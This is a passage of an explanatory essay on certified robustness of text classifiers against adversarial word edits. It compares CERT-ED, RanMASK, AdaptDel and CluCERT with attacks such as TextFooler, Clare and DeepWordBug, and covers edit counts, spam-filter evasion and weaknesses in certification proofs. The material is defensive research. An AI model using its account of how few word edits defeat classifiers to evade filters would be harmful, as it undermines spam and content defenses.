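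The high scores under Clare and BAE-I in 2024 mostly reflect the time limit. A smoothed classifier has to classify 100 copies for every query, so the attacks were slow. Clare averaged 504 seconds against CERT-ED and 527 against RanMASK, with a limit of 600. When the attacks had two hours, accuracy under Clare fell by about 15 points for CERT-ED and 17 for RanMASK, and RanMASK's lead of nearly 11 points under BAE-I disappeared. The newer scores may still be too high, because on AG News Clare averaged 8,891 queries against CERT-ED, far more than 3,000.

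Huang and colleagues report that CERT-ED did better than RanMASK in 38 of 50 combinations of dataset and attack, although their printed scores give 37. Half of the 50 combinations used transferred attacks, in which the texts were prepared against the undefended model. On IMDB, CERT-ED was ahead in seven of the ten attacks, usually by a few points or less. The transferred attacks were much weaker than the direct ones. CERT-ED correctly labeled 78.6% of the texts in TextFooler's transferred attack, but only 54.0% of reviews when TextFooler attacked it directly.

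AdaptDel's larger certificates brought no visible benefit under attack. Its scores are within five points of CERT-ED's, which is less than the sampling error of about seven points for 200 reviews. Huang and colleagues describe the two as broadly comparable and argue that they tuned the deletion rate for the worst case, not for these attacks. FreeLB, which has no certificate, scored 73.5% under Clare and 73.0% under BAE-I, higher than all three smoothed classifiers, but only 10.0% under TextFooler and 6.0% under BERT-Attack.

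### Two edits against thirteen

The certificates cover far fewer edits than attackers typically make. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, it changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in an average review. When CERT-ED deletes 90% of the words, its median certified radius is 2 edits and its maximum is 6. To cover 13 edits, it would have to delete 95% of the words and get an almost unanimous vote. Its median radius at 95% deletion is only 3.

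TextFooler doesn't look for the smallest successful edit, so the 13 words are not the fewest that would have worked. They also come from attacks on an undefended model, and a smoothed one may require more changes. But the attacks in the table were allowed more edits than the certificates cover, so CERT-ED's robust accuracy at two edits could be higher than its 54.0% under TextFooler. For the same reason, RanMASK's 45.9% under DeepWordBug in 2024 is consistent with a certified accuracy of at least 50% at two changed words.

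Some real attacks fall within the certified radius. Huang and colleagues show a spam message that the Clare attack got past an undefended filter by inserting two words. CERT-ED certified its prediction for that message against up to three edits.

Each kind of certificate covers some edits that the other does not. For the median IMDB review, a radius of 2 covers about $10^{14}$ texts, while the synonym sets of Jia and colleagues allow $10^{31}$. The synonym sets include texts with three synonym swaps, which fall outside the radius, but they exclude a single typo, which the radius covers.

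### Large language models

CluCERT, from December 2025, certifies large language models that accept only text queries. Wang and colleagues have a language model keep only the most informative words. They then hide some of these at random and fill the gaps with synonyms, mostly from WordNet. They group the resulting copies by meaning and discard those outside the largest group. The language model classifies the rest, and the vote determines how many words an attacker can change without changing the predicted label.

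They tested CluCERT on SST2, AG News and a set of school mathematics problems, but not on IMDB or Amazon reviews. For SST2 they report a mean certified radius and, separately, the success rates of two attacks. The last two columns convert those rates to accuracy under attack:

| Method on SST2 | Mean certified radius | Clean accuracy (%) | TextBugger success (%) | DeepWordBug success (%) | Accuracy under TextBugger (%) | Accuracy under DeepWordBug (%) |
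|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 84.2 | 52.3 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 44.3 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 90.4 | 44.6 | 35.7 | 50.1 | 58.1 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 91.0 | 41.3 | 31.2 | 53.4 | 62.6 |

SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills the gaps. The three methods rank in the same order under certification and under attack, but Wang and colleagues certified ChatGPT-3.5 and attacked Vicuna, a much smaller open model. The scores therefore don't give both a lower and an upper bound on either model's robust accuracy.

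The proof also doesn't seem to fit the method. It assumes that two copies are identical if they show the same original words, which is true only if those words alone determine how the gaps are filled. But a WordNet synonym depends on the hidden word. If an attacker has replaced "thoughtful" with "polite", CluCERT fills that gap with a synonym of "polite", and the copies differ. Another problem is that the radius counts changes to the text shortened in the first step, but an attacker edits the full text, where changing one word could affect which other words the language model keeps.

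### When an allowed edit changes the sentiment

Inserting one word turns "This film is good" into "This film is not good". If a classifier labels the first sentence positive and has a certificate for one edit, it must also label the second one positive, which is wrong even though the certificate is valid.

Certified accuracy doesn't measure this mistake, because it uses the original text's label as the correct one for every allowed edit. If a test set contained both sentences, at most one of them could count as certified at one edit. But IMDB reviews differ in so many words that such pairs hardly ever occur. A classifier can therefore raise its certified accuracy by ignoring differences that change the sentiment for a reader.

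Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sentiment of a text may depend on a single adjective. When Zeng and colleagues hid 90% of the words in SST2 texts, the classifier's accuracy fell to 49.6%. They explain the drop with the example of a text whose only emotional word is "love". If most copies of the text hide that word, most votes are guesses. Long reviews usually repeat their verdict in several places, so two edits are less likely to reverse the sentiment of a 231-word review than that of a ten-word sentence.

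Synonym sets can also be too wide, even without chains that link "good" to "bad". SAFER's lists include words with a cosine similarity of 0.8, below the minimum of 0.9 that Morris and colleagues based on human ratings. The two teams prepared their word vectors differently, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but SAFER's certificates probably cover many swaps that those raters would have rejected.

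It is uncertain how often successful attacks keep a review's meaning. When Morris and colleagues applied stricter rules, TextFooler found no acceptable edit for about five in six of the IMDB reviews on which it had fooled BERT. But in the Text-CRS paper by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT rated 73% of successful adversarial texts as similar to the originals. Similarity is a weaker test than keeping the sentiment, because two reviews of the same film can be similar and still differ in their verdict. The strict thresholds of Morris and colleagues probably reject some harmless swaps.

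Even the favorable figure would change the attack scores considerably. If 27% of TextFooler's successes in Zhang and colleagues' tests don't count, BERT's accuracy under attack on IMDB rises from about 20% to about 39%.

### The price of a guarantee

Zeng and colleagues write that people should judge whether an edit changes a text's meaning. If annotators would give the edited text a different label, or can't decide on one, the text doesn't count as an adversarial example. Their definition of certified robustness includes this condition, but their formula depends only on the number of changed words. No annotator could read $10^{14}$ texts, and nobody has a formula for "same meaning" that could replace annotators in a proof.

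Every guarantee covers a stated set of edits, which will only approximate the edits an attacker would make. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. This is a good reason to accept an imperfect set, but some sets are still better than others.

If the set of certified edits is too wide, the guarantee still covers the edits that keep the meaning, since a proof for every replacement of two words also holds for those replacements. But the extra width makes the guarantee harder to obtain and favors classifiers that overlook real changes of sentiment. A set that is too narrow makes the proof easier, but the guarantee doesn't apply to edits outside the set.

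Certifying against a wide set of edits works better for some tasks than others. Spam messages and IMDB reviews have almost the same average length, 228 and 231 words. With 90% deletion, CERT-ED's median radius is 6 for spam, the highest possible, and 2 for IMDB. Spam filters can rely on evidence from the whole message, and spammers have an obvious reason to attack them. Huang and colleagues included spam and unreliable news in their tests partly because they doubted that anyone has much incentive to attack a classifier of film reviews.
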